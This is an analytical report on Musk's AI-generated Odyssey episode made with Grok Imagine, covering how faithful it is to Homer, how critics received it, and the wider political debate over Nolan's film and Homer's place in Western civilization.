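The English dialogue is a better target for criticism. Several good translations of Homer are out of copyright, so the makers could have used his speeches for free. GeekTyrant quotes Penelope calling her husband "my love" as she sends him to war. Homer's Penelope doesn't talk like this. When she finally accepts that the stranger in her house is her husband, she calls him by name and asks him not to be angry. The warriors' shout of "vengeance!" is closer to Homer. In the *Iliad* (2.354–356), old Nestor tells the Greeks that nobody should hurry home before taking revenge for Helen's struggles and groans.

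In the Belgian review *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, Alexander (2026) complains that the characters are strangely polite. While one of them talks, the rest stand motionless and wait for their cue. This may be where the episode comes closest to Homer, though probably by accident. In Homer's assemblies a herald hands the speaker a staff, and the others usually hear him out. That custom doesn't explain the blank stares that Alexander also describes.

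### How much of the opening comes from Homer

The *Odyssey* begins after the Greeks leave for Troy, but several of its characters recall the departure, so readers can check the episode's scenes against those accounts.

Odysseus's reluctance to join the war has good support in the Odyssey. In the last book, Agamemnon's ghost reminds one of the dead suitors that he and Menelaus came to Ithaca to fetch Odysseus for the war, that the voyage took a month, and that Odysseus was very hard to persuade (24.115–119). Homer does not report the conversation or say why Odysseus held back, so a scriptwriter who wants to show the argument is entitled to make up the words.

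The episode departs from Homer in the part it gives Penelope. In Homer, the two kings persuade Odysseus to go. Penelope describes the farewell in Book 18 (lines 257–270). Odysseus took her right hand by the wrist and told her that not all the Greeks would come home, because the Trojans were good fighters, and that he didn't know whether he would survive. He told her to look after his parents and, when their son had grown a beard, to marry whomever she liked. Nothing here suggests that she wanted him to go, and elsewhere in the poem she calls Troy "Evil-Ilium" and says that one shouldn't even name it.

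Penelope's account may not be entirely reliable. She gives it in front of the suitors, just before she persuades them to bring her presents, and some scholars suspect that she invents Odysseus's advice to remarry. Even so, it is the only farewell between them in the poem, and its fourteen lines would make a good scene. A wife who urges her unwilling husband to do his duty is a modern invention that goes against the little Homer tells us.

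Telemachus was a baby at his mother's breast when the army left for Troy, as Agamemnon recalls in the underworld (11.447–449). National Geographic's *Was Odysseus actually a hero?* describes his search for his father in the opening books as partly an attempt to get to know him. The episode cuts between the war and a young Telemachus learning to fight. The ages can work if he is no more than about ten when Troy falls.

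Homer has no such training scene, and it fits poorly with what Telemachus says about himself. In the second book, he complains to the people of Ithaca that his household is too weak to drive the suitors out and has never learned to fight (2.60–62). He must have learned something, because he later kills several of them, but his helplessness sets the first four books in motion. If he is already a capable young warrior in Episode 1, a later episode will have to explain why he hasn't stopped a hundred suitors from eating his livestock.

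The fleet and the battle belong to the wider legend, and both have a basis in Homer. The *Iliad* describes the gathering of the Greek ships and a few weeks of fighting near the end of the war, and the *Odyssey* often refers back to Troy. The seasick soldier is a harmless invention. Greeks certainly got seasick, and the word "nausea" comes from their word for a ship.

Anyone who knows the legend will also look for a scene that isn't in Homer, in which Odysseus pretends to be mad to avoid the war. The story was in the *Cypria*, an epic about the start of the war that survives only in summary and fragments, and later writers added details. In the best-known version, he yokes two mismatched animals and ploughs nonsensically until Palamedes, a clever Greek whom Homer never mentions, puts the baby Telemachus in front of the plough. Odysseus swerves, which proves that he is sane.

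It is unclear whether Episode 1 includes this, and GeekTyrant's fairly full account doesn't mention it. Alexander's review is tagged with Palamedes's name, which suggests that he may appear or at least be mentioned, but it is also tagged with Elliot Page, who is not in the episode. If the scene is there, it would be the makers' best possible choice from outside Homer, because Odysseus would be trying to trick his way out of trouble. In GeekTyrant's account, he instead gets angry, hits the table and leaves.

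As it stands, Episode 1 keeps some of Homer's facts but little of his method, and this matters more for "the art of Homer" than any single invention does. Homer keeps Odysseus out of sight for four books and has the characters recall the past out of order. The episode shows Odysseus at once, has a narrator explain the past at length, and begins more or less at the beginning. The poem also has a narrator, who asks the Muse to tell him the story and to start wherever she likes, but he takes only ten lines to get to the gods. The makers could still rearrange the material in a finished film and use these scenes as flashbacks.

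### Nolan's departures by the same test

Nolan also drew on Homer, other ancient authors and his own imagination, and his inventions change Homer's plot more than anything reviewers have reported from Episode 1. His Odysseus gives up the kingdom that Homer's fights to recover, while a seasick soldier in Episode 1 doesn't affect the ending. Jackie Murray, a classicist quoted in University at Buffalo's *‘Nolan’s Odyssey is not historically accurate, but neither was Homer’s’* (2026), says that Nolan shifts the moral emphasis from revenge and glory to accountability for an unjust war, and calls the result a "fresh and plausible interpretation". The shouts of "vengeance!" in Episode 1 are weak evidence that it stays closer to the older emphasis.

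Nolan put a large part of the poem on screen and kept its broken chronology. Every scene in GeekTyrant's account of Episode 1 takes place before the *Odyssey* starts, so the episode's makers have not yet had to adapt anything that Homer narrates directly. They have had far less opportunity to be faithful or unfaithful, so comparing the number of departures from Homer in each work would unfairly favor the episode.

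One of the scholars in Migdol and Suaya's round table at the Getty found the charges of inaccuracy against Nolan's casting comical, because the singers who made these poems had no fixed canon to depart from. An ancient singer could have given Penelope a patriotic speech or Telemachus a fencing lesson, and nobody could have called it wrong. The same defence therefore applies to Wonder Studios, but not to Musk, who promised to be true to Homer in particular.

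### The verdicts

| Part of the pledge | Evidence on 5 December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full length | Seven minutes, against a minimum of more than 40 and a typical 90 | Not met |
| Finished by 31 December | 26 days left, no second episode found and no schedule | Still open, but very unlikely |
| Made by Grok Imagine | The tool supplied the images; a human director and a studio chose and edited them; nobody has said who wrote the script or supplied the voices | Met on the looser reading, not on the strict one |
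| Historically accurate | Armour reportedly centuries too late for Troy and partly too late for Homer; ships reportedly Roman in style; no named expert has assessed the ships, buildings or faces | Fails on armour, probably on ships; the rest unproven |
| True to the art of Homer | Odysseus's reluctance is in the poem; Penelope's urging and Telemachus's training are not; the story starts before Homer's and proceeds roughly in order | Partly met on events, not met on storytelling |

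## October and November 2026: the contest between AI and a human filmmaker

Nearly all reviewers disliked Episode 1, although Musk's chatbot had predicted much better reviews. They judged it as a film, though Musk had never promised a good one. The Telegraph gave it no stars and The Guardian gave it one, according to *Anmelderne slagter Elon Musks AI-udgave af Odysseen* (Hartung, 2026), an article in the Danish tabloid B.T. The Telegraph's critic found the video so sloppy and unsettling that it was hard to look at. The Guardian's critic called it boring and pointless.

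The reviewers knew that the pictures were AI-generated and that Musk was behind the project, and some of them judged him along with the video. TechRadar's Eric Hal Schwartz calls the episode "a spectacular failure" whose "ugly origins make it even worse", referring to Musk's attacks on Nyong'o and Page. Musk's motives have no bearing on whether a battle scene is dull. But dislike of his politics can't explain the whole reception, since The Telegraph, a conservative newspaper, gave the episode its lowest mark.

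### Faces, movement and space

*A road to nowhere* (Caldon, 2026), a review in the University of Warwick's student newspaper, gives the longest list of visual faults. The characters move oddly or stand a little too still, and parts of a face stay fixed while everything around them moves. A person who shouts moves the forehead, cheeks and neck as well as the mouth, and viewers notice when one of these stays still, even if they can't say what is wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that people online similarly ridiculed the plastic-looking characters and jarring scene changes. *„Odyseja” Elona Muska tworzona przez AI jest tak zła* (2026), an article in the Polish magazine PC Format, describes a wave of mockery on X and agrees that the footage looks terrible.

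Caldon also complains of "incoherent geography", which in film criticism usually means that viewers can't work out where people are in relation to each other. If Odysseus looks to the right at Penelope, she normally has to look to the left in the next shot, or the two seem to be facing the same way. A film crew gets much of this right without trying because the actors are in one room. When clips are generated separately, somebody has to plan and check the positions. Caldon gives no example, however, and may mean the jumps between Ithaca and Troy.

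The faces in the episode are interchangeable, according to *Grok's AI-generated Odyssey series is seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully* (Vargas, 2026). A vague prompt can cause both this and the nearly opposite problem of a face that changes from clip to clip. Given such a prompt, the program tends to produce a typical Greek soldier, so two soldiers may look like brothers, while neither looks quite the same twice.

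### Story and acting

Boredom was the most common complaint. TechCrunch's reviewer had trouble paying attention before the halfway point and did not look forward to another seven minutes, according to *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’*. GamesRadar+ warned that the battle "might send you to sleep".

Hawking (2026) gives the best account of why the episode is dull in *Elon Musk’s AI-Generated ‘Odyssey’ Is Here to Save Western Civilization*, on the technology site Gizmodo. He finds no coherent narrative, only a series of solemn shots that "allude to a story rather than try to actually tell it". Odysseus hits the table because he is angry, and the Greeks shout for vengeance because they want vengeance. In most good scenes, one person wants something, another resists, and by the end somebody has given way or learned something. The quarrel over the war could have been a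 scene like this, since Odysseus starts out refusing to go, but in Hawking's account Penelope simply tells him that he must. The seasick soldier is a stock character, the overconfident joker who turns out to be weak.

Hawking compares the result to a trailer, or to the kind of video-game introduction that players skip. In June, viewers had admired David Thompson's two-minute *Iliad* trailer, which also consisted of short, impressive shots. A trailer doesn't have to develop anything, because the film will do that. Episode 1 seems to use much the same method for more than three times as long, without a film to follow.

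Reviewers also agreed that the speech sounded unnatural. GamesRadar+ found the line deliveries stilted, Vargas found the performances robotic, and Caldon thought the characters pronounced every word too carefully and without emotion. It is unclear how much of this Grok Imagine caused, because neither company has said whether the voices belong to actors. Lines like "vengeance!" would also limit what a good actor could do.

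A better video generator would probably fix the frozen faces and might help with the staging, but it would not give Penelope a reason for sending her husband to war. The complaints about boredom are therefore more serious for Walker and whoever wrote the script, though less informative about the technology.

### "Nobody made it"

Caldon's main objection would apply however much the pictures improved. "Nobody made it, so what's there to discuss?" Caldon asks. Caldon argues that a program can only carry out its prompt and can't interpret a story, so its images contain no intentions for an audience to discover, which leaves the audience nothing to argue about. For Caldon, arguing is much of the point of art. Caldon disliked Pattinson's performance in Nolan's film, the heavy editing and what seemed a strangely Christian morality, but enjoyed debating these faults because only people could have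 committed them.

This is partly true, since quite possibly nobody chose details in Episode 1 such as the colour of a cloak. But filmmakers have always used things that nobody designed. Nolan filmed one important scene with Damon in a real stormy sea. He chose to film there and kept the shots he liked, but he did not choose the shape of the waves. Walker presumably also kept the clips he liked, though the program had determined far more of what was in them. The difference is large but one of degree, and it would shrink if a director wrote more detailed instructions and supplied more of his own drawings.

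Critics also found intention in the episode. Hawking calls Penelope a "dutiful tradwife", internet slang for a woman who embraces a traditional, submissive role in marriage. Schwartz thinks "petty bigotries" lie behind the whole project. If someone intended Penelope to please conservative viewers, the episode can't also be meaningless. Caldon runs into the same problem by reading the video as an expression of the conservative wish never to face a challenge. Caldon also says that AI work can never produce differing opinions, but The Telegraph's critic thought the episode horrifying, The Guardian's thought it boring, and some people on X thought it promising.

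A weaker version of Caldon's argument is more convincing. People made fewer of the decisions in Episode 1 than they would in an ordinary film, and nobody has explained the decisions they did make. The Grok Imagine account could have answered part of this objection by publishing the breakdown it offered.

### What reviewers and defenders liked

The scenery got the best reviews. Vargas thought the program could create convincing ancient landscapes. Hawking agreed that they looked realistic, although he found some of the wide shots weaker. He also noted that everybody had the right number of fingers, and he found a baby, presumably Telemachus, "only vaguely terrifying". He admitted that AI video had improved a lot since its comical early days only a couple of years before.

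TechCrunch's reviewer found the pictures more convincing than some of the AI videos Musk had recently posted. The clip that came with the pledge was easy to criticize for its confused rowers and the foam earplugs that Digital Camera World spotted. Reviewers of Episode 1 don't report anything as obviously wrong. The apparent improvement over three months could be due to the tool, to Walker or to both, because different people made the two videos and Grok Imagine's best model gained the ability to use reference images at the end of July.

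Some X users defended the episode as a step forward. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes one who saw a lot of room for improvement and added that "the good news is there will be growth". The pictures seem likely to improve, but improvement in the storytelling, which drew most of the complaints, is less certain.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes the business case for studios like Wonder: filmmakers are "becoming founders" as production costs collapse. This is a better argument for AI video than anything in Episode 1. A director with $5,000 can't hire a fleet or fill a beach with soldiers, and so has to generate the ships or do without them. Several reviewers thought the generated ships looked good. But making ships cheaper doesn't improve the dialogue, which was never the expensive part of a film.

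Barmack takes a more cynical view in *Elon Musk's 'Odyssey' and the Coming Mockbuster Wave*. A mockbuster is a cheap film that copies the title or subject of a blockbuster to benefit from its publicity. Universal spent about $125 million on marketing *The Odyssey*, and Barmack argues that Grok doesn't need to beat Nolan as long as it can benefit from that campaign. Episode 1 came out too late to benefit from the excitement of the opening weekend, but it still received coverage from Denmark to Bangladesh, which a seven-minute advertisement for a video generator would not normally get. Most of the coverage was mocking, and it is unclear whether such attention brings in customers.

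### Nolan on AI

On 19 July, before Musk made the pledge, Nolan told the French YouTube channel HugoDécrypte that AI was like a Trojan Horse made of glass, which everybody knows has Greeks inside, according to 권 (2026), in *'오디세이' 놀런 "AI는 트로이목마…AI 반감은 건강한 회의주의"*, in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. He said that he had never seen a technology "so completely rejected by the public", according to the bdnews24.com article. He thought that suspicion of AI was at its height, especially among the young, and that it was healthy. GamesRadar+'s *As several AI versions of The Odyssey emerge* also reports his view that people have to look at AI with scepticism.

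The image is a good one, but it is less reassuring in Homer's version of the story, where the Trojans also suspected the horse. They argued about whether to break it open, throw it off a cliff or keep it as an offering to the gods, and they kept it (8.505–510). People can distrust a technology and still use it. Nolan may be right about the public's attitude, but wrong if he expects that distrust to keep AI out of films.

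Nolan has a stake in this, since real ships and locations were a large part of his film's appeal. The columnist Michelle Goldberg reports that he spoke of a renewed interest in tactile storytelling, meaning stories that feel physically real. She sees the film as a rebuke to Musk's faith in art made by machines. Its ticket sales fit her view but don't prove it, because the first two *Avatar* films earned even more with mostly computer-generated images. Those films still relied on human actors and thousands of artists.

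Nolan does not seem to have commented on Episode 1 itself, and Musk, Walker and the two companies do not seem to have answered the reviews.

### Does the episode prove that human filmmakers are better?

According to the full title of TechRadar's review, Musk tried to show Grok could beat Nolan and instead "proved why human filmmakers matter". Many others drew the same conclusion, some well before the episode came out in October. In July, Den of Geek's *Elon Musk’s AI Odyssey Redo Should Kill AI Movie Talk* argued that no machine could make what audiences look for in a film. Gizmodo's *@Grok, Can All the Money in the World Buy Good Taste?* predicted a disaster. That prediction was roughly right for the first seven minutes, but critics who had settled the general question in July can't have based their view on the episode.

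The contest was very uneven. Nolan's film cost about $1.4 million a minute, so seven minutes of it cost about $10 million on average, roughly two-thirds of all the money Wonder Studios is known to have raised. Nolan had a cast and crew of thousands, and his film was released seventeen months after shooting began. Episode 1 came out three months after the pledge. Nobody has said how many people worked on it, but it was certainly not thousands. Nolan's film is also complete, while Walker has released one episode, in which the story has barely begun.

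Nolan is one of the most successful directors alive, so a contest with his film doesn't prove much about human filmmakers in general. The best AI film of the year might well have beaten a randomly chosen human short film from YouTube, and that wouldn't prove much either. A general claim needs more than one work on each side, and the works should have similar lengths and budgets.

The biggest problem with the conclusion is that people directed both productions. If human filmmakers matter, Walker mattered too, and some of what reviewers disliked is probably his doing. Viewers can't tell how much from Episode 1, because they see only the combined result of his choices, the writer's choices and the program's output. Even Musk seems to have assumed that an AI film needs a person in charge. After the *Iliad* trailer in June, he publicly asked its creator, "Want to make a full movie?"

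Musk can't complain about the comparison, though, because he invited it. He made the promise in the week after Nolan's film opened, following months of attacks on its director. Just before the pledge, someone on X suggested that he give Mel Gibson $100 million for an *Odyssey*, and he replied "I'm down," Digital Camera World reports. Gizmodo reports that he quickly moved from that idea to having Grok make the film.

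The difference in budget is less of an excuse for Musk than it would be for Walker. If AI is supposed to make $250 million and a crew of thousands unnecessary, then comparing a cheap AI film with an expensive ordinary one is the right test, and Grok Imagine has so far failed it.

Episode 1 is also good evidence of what AI video could do in October 2026. SpaceXAI owns the tool and had strong reason to show it at its best. The company worked with a professional AI studio and knew that the press would compare the result with Nolan's film. If this was their best material, they probably could not yet make a feature that would hold an audience. The episode is much weaker evidence of what other people could do with the same tool, or what the next version will do. Hawking's remark about the early days of AI video is a reason not to treat the episode as the limit of the technology.

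### Other AI films and viewer tests

A series about the American Revolution comes closer to separating the filmmaker's effect from the tool's. Primordial Soup, the AI studio of *Black Swan* director Darren Aronofsky, makes *On This Day… 1776* with *Time* magazine. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) describes it as a year-long series of short videos, each about what happened on that day 250 years earlier. AI tools generate realistic scenes with George Washington, Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin, and members of the American actors' union voice them. In the first video, dated 1 January, Washington raises a flag in Massachusetts. In the second, Franklin urges Paine to write the pamphlet that became *Common Sense*.

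Ben Bitonti, the president of Time Studios, called the series an example of "artist-led" AI that was "not replacing craft but expanding what's possible". The Guardian's reviewer of Episode 1 wrote that nobody believes AI has artistic value, only economic value, according to Hartung. Bitonti says otherwise, though he has an interest in promoting the series.

Kotaku, a video-game site, reviewed the series as harshly as anyone had reviewed Episode 1, describing the first eight minutes as "horror" and the project as slop. The series came from a famous filmmaker's studio and Musk had nothing to do with it, so it seems unlikely that his unpopularity or Walker's relative obscurity fully explains the reception of Episode 1. Using professional actors' voices did not prevent a bad review either. Two explanations remain, and one review can't separate them: the generated pictures may put viewers off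 regardless of who directs them, or critics may dislike AI films on principle.

Wonder Studios' anthology, *Beyond the Loop*, would be another useful comparison, because the same studio made it using a different company's video program. Its view count shows that people were willing to click on an AI film, but not how many finished or enjoyed it.

Blind tests avoid the bias that can arise when critics know what they are watching. In the best-known blind tests of AI video, viewers see two clips that different programs made from the same prompt, and choose the better one without knowing which program made it. A rating system borrowed from chess turns thousands of these votes into scores. If one program leads another by 100 points, viewers should prefer its clip about 64% of the time.

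Grok Imagine has done well in outside tests. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that version 1.0 matched or beat the leading models on quality, at a lower price than the expensive ones. So the weaknesses of Episode 1 probably don't come from an unusually bad tool, and a rival generator might have produced much the same faces and movements. But these benchmarks compare AI programs with each other, not with a human crew. They also usually use clips of a few seconds, which don't need a plot. A program could therefore produce what Vargas called "seven minutes of nothing happening beautifully" even if it won nearly every vote.

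Nobody seems to have tested Episode 1 itself in this way. Such a test would be worthwhile because psychologists have found, mostly with still pictures and poems, that people tend to rate the same work lower if they believe AI made it. This effect may have lowered reviewers' opinions of the episode, though it probably doesn't explain all of their boredom.

A blind test of a whole film is difficult at present because viewers can usually tell when a film is AI-generated. X users said straight away that Episode 1 was obviously AI. One alternative would be to film the episode's script with actors and ordinary cameras on a small budget. If audiences were still bored, the script would be at fault, and a better generator wouldn't help. The opposite experiment would be to generate a scene from Nolan's screenplay, perhaps the one in which Menelaus talks about the horse and Telemachus starts to cry,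 and see whether it moves anyone.

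## The argument over Homer and Western civilization

Gizmodo's headline for its review of Episode 1 joked that the video was here to save Western civilization. Musk does not seem to have mentioned Western civilization in any post about Nolan's film or the AI version, and none of the episode's defenders seems to have said that it protects the West. The people who did talk about defending Western civilization were mostly conservative commentators, and they were attacking Nolan's film rather than promoting Musk's version.

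### Who said what

Musk wrote about race, prizes and respect for Homer. He called Nolan an "anti-White racist" who had "desecrated" the poem. On 16 May he endorsed a sarcastic proposal to cast white actors in famous Black roles, commenting "A glaringly obvious double-standard", according to Quillette's *Homeric Heresies* (2026). New Lines Magazine quotes him as writing that Nolan was "pissing on Homer's grave". Greek Reporter describes what may be the same post as a video of a dancing pastor, with a caption about Nolan "peeing" on the grave. Musk addressed heritage only by writing "True" under other people's complaints that the film insulted the Greeks and their culture.

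The press has also credited Musk with other people's words. According to Quay, in *The Epic Movie Elon Musk Should Be Making Instead*, the wish for dialogue in Homeric Greek seems to have started with John Carter, a pseudonymous blogger. It was part of the proposal for a Mel Gibson film that Musk had welcomed, which also asked for accurate "ships, armour, weapons, and casting". Quillette puts the phrase "erase European history" in quotation marks when describing what Musk and Matt Walsh objected to, but doesn't say who wrote it. Ms. Magazine's *Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’ Reclaims the Diversity of the Ancient World* (2026) says that the commentators who echoed Musk considered the poem "an exclusive legacy heralding Western civilization". That is the magazine's description of their beliefs, not a quotation from anyone it names.

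Others invoked Western civilization explicitly. To Vima reports that on 13 May the conservative author Eric Metaxas denounced Nolan's "sacrilege" on X as a "lover of Western Civilization" and the son of a Greek immigrant. On 6 June the libertarian author James Keena called the film part of "an ongoing assault on Western civilization" in Blaze Media's *Christopher Nolan’s shocking woke sellout* (2026). He argued that progressives can't stand a strong man who comes home to his family and restores order, and that collectivists have to destroy the West to make room for a socialist revolution. On 26 July Kass wrote in *Beware of Geeks Bearing Grifts* (2026) that all Western literature grows from the *Odyssey*, "which is why the left must destroy it".

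Keena spoke six weeks before the film opened. The film turned out to be about a strong man who comes home to his family and kills the men who have taken over his house. Nolan's Odysseus gives up his throne afterwards, but that is far from an assault on the family.

Conservatives also disagreed among themselves. Quay describes them arguing over whether the film was "woke or secretly based" ("based" is approving slang on the right), and whether seeing it made a person "an enemy of Western Civilization". Jacobin's *Christopher Nolan vs. the Chuds* (2026) claims that nearly everyone on the right was furious, "from Elon Musk to the Daily Wire". But the Daily Wire also published Schultz's *Go Ahead, Watch ‘The Odyssey’*, which recommended the film because it came from "a foundational Western story".

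### What an adapter owes

A better argument for protecting Homer than most of these posts make is that a founding work gives strangers a common stock of characters and situations. People can call a harmful computer program a Trojan horse because the story is so well known. James Joyce could turn Odysseus into a Dublin advertising salesman because his readers knew what he was changing. So each generation needs at least one version that keeps the characters recognizable, and for many people a $250 million film called *The Odyssey* will be the only version they ever see. A director who takes the title, and the audience that comes with it, arguably also takes on the duty of handing the story over, which is the meaning of the Latin root of "tradition", according to the University of Sydney article on the film.

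The classicist Victor Davis Hanson made a more specific case the day before the American release. In *Homer’s ‘The Odyssey’ Is About Duty, Loyalty, and Family*, Hanson (2026) calls the poem "the national epic of the Greek people" and asks why Nolan could not find a Greek Helen or a Greek Penelope. He compares the result to a remake of *How the West Was Won* with no American actors. He is less concerned about an actor's race, which he thinks matters only if it is central to the character or if changing it alters what the author intended. He said he would suspend judgement until he had seen the film.

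If the point is to keep the characters recognizable, Odysseus matters much more than Helen's skin color, because Helen is on screen only briefly in Nolan's film. Nolan's Odysseus has lost his cunning, as several classicists complained. Isabella Reinhardt, a classics professor at the University of Austin, came closer to this problem than the posts about Nyong'o did. In Public's *Isabella Reinhardt*, she worried before the release that "the idea of a hero is being degraded", though she was criticizing Emily Wilson's translation.

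People can also lose a tradition by not reading it. In *Is the wisdom of Homer immune to cancel culture?*, Hanson describes a Massachusetts teacher who was "very proud" that her school had dropped the *Odyssey*. He and John Heath had warned of something like this in the 1990s in *Who Killed Homer?*, which blamed academic fashions and narrow specialization for the decline of classics. Nolan's film has helped by this measure, since New Lines Magazine reports that it led thousands of people to buy the poem.

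### Greeks, race and rewriting

Ancient Greeks would not have recognized the West that Keena and Kass are defending. The historian Bret Devereaux writes in *Why Stone-Faced Fascists Keep Getting Antiquity Wrong* (The Bulwark, 2026) that Greeks and Romans had plenty of prejudices, but these don't match modern racism. Gauls, Britons and Germans could seem more foreign to them than Egyptians or Persians, and the historian Herodotus thought Egypt was in some ways more civilized than Greece. In *Odious Odysseys* (2026), the Greek-Australian lawyer and poet Kalimniou goes further, arguing that Homer's heroes had no idea of "Greekness" in the modern sense, only of tribe, region and rank.

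Thucydides made a similar point in the fifth century BC, writing that Homer never calls the whole army at Troy "Hellenes", the later name for Greeks, and never calls other peoples barbarians.

The reply is weaker for the centuries after Homer. Herodotus has the Athenians speak of the blood, language, shrines and customs that all Greeks share. He also repeats a Persian story that the enmity between Asia and Greece began with the Trojan War. A Greek of his time could therefore have understood the claim that Homer belonged to the Greeks.

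Ancient writers also changed Homer freely. Cunliffe (2026), in *Who owns the Odyssey?*, points out that Euripides retold the sack of Troy from the captured women's point of view some three hundred years after Homer. Virgil retold the same night four centuries after that, with similar doubts about what the Greeks had done. Euripides took even more liberties in *Helen*, where Helen spends the whole war in Egypt while the armies fight over a phantom, a much larger change than a different complexion.

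Odysseus has changed at least as often. Boston University's *Why Is Homer’s Odyssey Suddenly Everywhere?* cites the scholar W. B. Stanford, who argued in 1954 that Odysseus is so adaptable because his main gift, intelligence, can be either wisdom or mere cunning. Dante put him in hell, and Monteverdi wrote an opera about his return in 1640. Quillette concludes that people who want to protect the Western tradition from such reinterpretation have misunderstood the tradition.

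All this shows that Nolan was entitled to change the story, which few of his serious critics deny, but it does not show that his changes were good. Euripides could also count on his audience to know Homer well, and Nolan could not.

### How Homer became Western

The Romans traced their origins to the losing side of the Trojan War. In Virgil's *Aeneid*, a band of Trojans escapes the burning city, and their descendants found Rome. Quay says that Westerners have treated the poem as "their own origin story" for 2,000 years. Reade (2025) reports in *Why Is the Right Obsessed With Epic Poetry?* that Musk wondered on X in September 2023 whether "exiles from Troy" had started Rome. If the West did begin this way, its ancestors in the *Odyssey* are the Trojans, whom Odysseus tricked and slaughtered.

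For most of the Middle Ages, few people in western Europe could read Greek, and they knew the story of Troy from Latin versions. Greek-speaking scribes in the Byzantine Empire kept copying Homer, and Italians learned to read him from Greek teachers at the start of the Renaissance. Kalimniou uses this history to argue against claiming Homer as the exclusive property of one ethnic group, because Greeks themselves spread the poems abroad.

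European admirers later turned ancient Greece into the West's ancestor. By the time modern Greece became independent around 1830, Kalimniou writes, they had already decided that its past meant marble, reason and democracy. Travellers were disappointed to meet Orthodox villagers shaped by Byzantium and Ottoman rule, and northern Europeans did not always count Greeks as fully white. Greek migrants in English-speaking countries learned to mention Homer and Socrates when they wanted respect, which helps to explain why some of their descendants took Nolan's casting so personally.

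New Lines Magazine lists political uses of the same ancestry by British imperialists, American revolutionaries and far-right marchers in Europe, who have recently displayed Spartan helmets. The list also includes the classical education programme that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, set up in 2023. Whatever his motives, that example seems out of place, because most classicists want schoolchildren to read ancient Greek texts.

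Devereaux describes a version of this on X, where pseudonymous "statue accounts", which use Greek or Roman sculptures as profile pictures, have gathered hundreds of thousands of followers since Musk bought the site in 2022. He says that almost none of their owners can read Greek or Latin and that many are openly racist, and he blames Musk for tilting the site's algorithm in their favour. Not knowing the languages matters less than Devereaux suggests, because most people who love Homer read him in translation. His better point is that the owners want the poems to teach a simple lesson about greatness, which Homer doesn't supply. In the *Odyssey*, for example, the ghost of Achilles says he would rather be a poor man's labourer than king of the dead.

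The usual definition of Western civilization, as Greek thought joined to biblical faith, is also fairly recent. The Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, cites a 1967 essay by the philosopher Leo Strauss for it. It adds that the historians Guelzo and Hankins, who wrote *The Golden Thread*, a history of the West, know that the idea is recent. In *On Ezra Klein’s review of Nolan’s Odyssey, New York Times July 31*, Michael Shanks calls "Judaeo-Christian" largely a twentieth-century American coinage and says that it gave the West a shared moral pedigree during the Second World War and the Cold War.

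A tradition can be real even if its name is recent. Kirk Center's *Losing Homer*, a review of a book by the classicist James Porter, accepts that Westerners have long used Homer as "cultural capital", but argues that this is "not entirely artificial". Virgil studied Homer, and Dante studied Virgil. Writers made these connections by reading and rewriting earlier work, so the connections have little to do with ancestry. The commentator Matt Yglesias, whose argument Quillette calls the best defence of the film, says that if the canon is the common heritage of everyone in Western societies, a Black actress in one of its great roles has as good a claim to it as anyone else. He considers this a rather conservative idea.

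### Greek opinion

Metaxas and Hanson hardly distinguish between Greek and Western heritage, although the two claims lead to different conclusions. If the poem belongs to the Greeks, other Westerners have no special claim to it, whereas Nolan did not need to hire any Greeks if it belongs to the whole West.

A letter to Nolan in the *Greek City Times* tried to hold both positions. Townhall (2026) quotes its writers as addressing him "as a living people" and not as echoes from a museum, but they accepted that the *Odyssey* belongs in many ways to humanity. Greece's culture minister, Lina Mendoni, made a similar argument in November 2025 while asking UNESCO to support the return of the Parthenon Sculptures to Athens. She called the Parthenon "the symbol of Western Civilization", according to Orthodoxia News Agency's *Greece* (2025), and a heritage that belongs "not only to Greece", according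 to Protothema's *Lina Mendoni at UNESCO*. This position is consistent for sculptures, which can be in only one place, but Nolan's film doesn't deprive Athens of anything.

Audiences in Greece, however, received the film warmly, according to New Lines Magazine, which says the main political objection there came from Niki, a far-right party. Greek Reporter notes that Chris Cotonou, who complained in *The Guardian* about the lack of Greek actors, also thought Musk and others were attacking Nyong'o in bad faith.

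Kalimniou doesn't think it absurd to want more Greeks on screen, but he notes that the critics condemn Hollywood for taking Homer while also asking for parts in its adaptation. He argues that a people keeps its myths by remaking them, and asks, "where are the Greek reinterpretations themselves?" Greeks have produced more of these than he allows. In 1938 Nikos Kazantzakis published a sequel of 33,333 lines in which Odysseus tires of Ithaca and leaves for good, an ending somewhat like Nolan's. In 1995 Theodoros Angelopoulos directed *Ulysses' Gaze*, about a filmmaker's journey through the Balkans.

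### Caldon's reading

Caldon's essay of 9 November is the most ambitious attempt to connect the two productions to this argument. Caldon reads Nolan's film as partly a critique of the idea of a "West" whose purity needs defending against outsiders. "There is no West", Caldon writes, only violence that keeps a lie going. Caldon argues that the AI version serves to "consolidate a false world" that confirms what its creator already believes, which is "exactly the kind of cyclical mythmaking Nolan's movie criticised". Caldon never says that the episode restores a pure West, though a reader could easily take that from the essay.

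The film supports the first half well. Nolan's Ithacans live in fear of mysterious "people from the sea", and when Penelope learns what her husband did at Troy, she tells him he is one of them. New Lines Magazine reads the line as a rejection of xenophobia. It also points out that Nolan builds his plot around *xenia*, the Greek duty of hospitality to strangers, and says Afghans and Persians now observe this duty better than Europeans do.

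But a film can dispute the West's innocence without denying that the West exists. Shanks argues in *Nolan’s Odyssey (3)* (2026) that Nolan faithfully restages a nineteenth-century story about the rise and fall of civilization, and complains that hardly anyone else has questioned it. Dionysios Skliris, in the Greek outlet The Press Project, calls the film the great identity narrative of the West today. The Catholic classicist Jason Baxter, in *A Catholic classicist on Christopher Nolan’s ‘The Odyssey’* (2026), sees in it civilizations that collapse "but rise again". These critics seem to describe the film more accurately than Caldon's "There is no West" does, because a director who thought civilization was only a lie would be unlikely to spend three hours mourning its collapse.

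The second half is harder to support from Episode 1. In July, three months before anybody could watch it, Lee (2026) had already called the project racist in the title of *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version*. The best evidence for that reading is the cast's skin colour, which TechCrunch's reviewer mocked. But Hollywood's Greeks have nearly always been pale too, so Grok Imagine might well make them pale without being asked. Reviewers mention no speech about Greeks and barbarians and no villainous foreigners. The hero also doesn't want to fight and then suffers through the war, which would be an odd way to glorify the Greeks.

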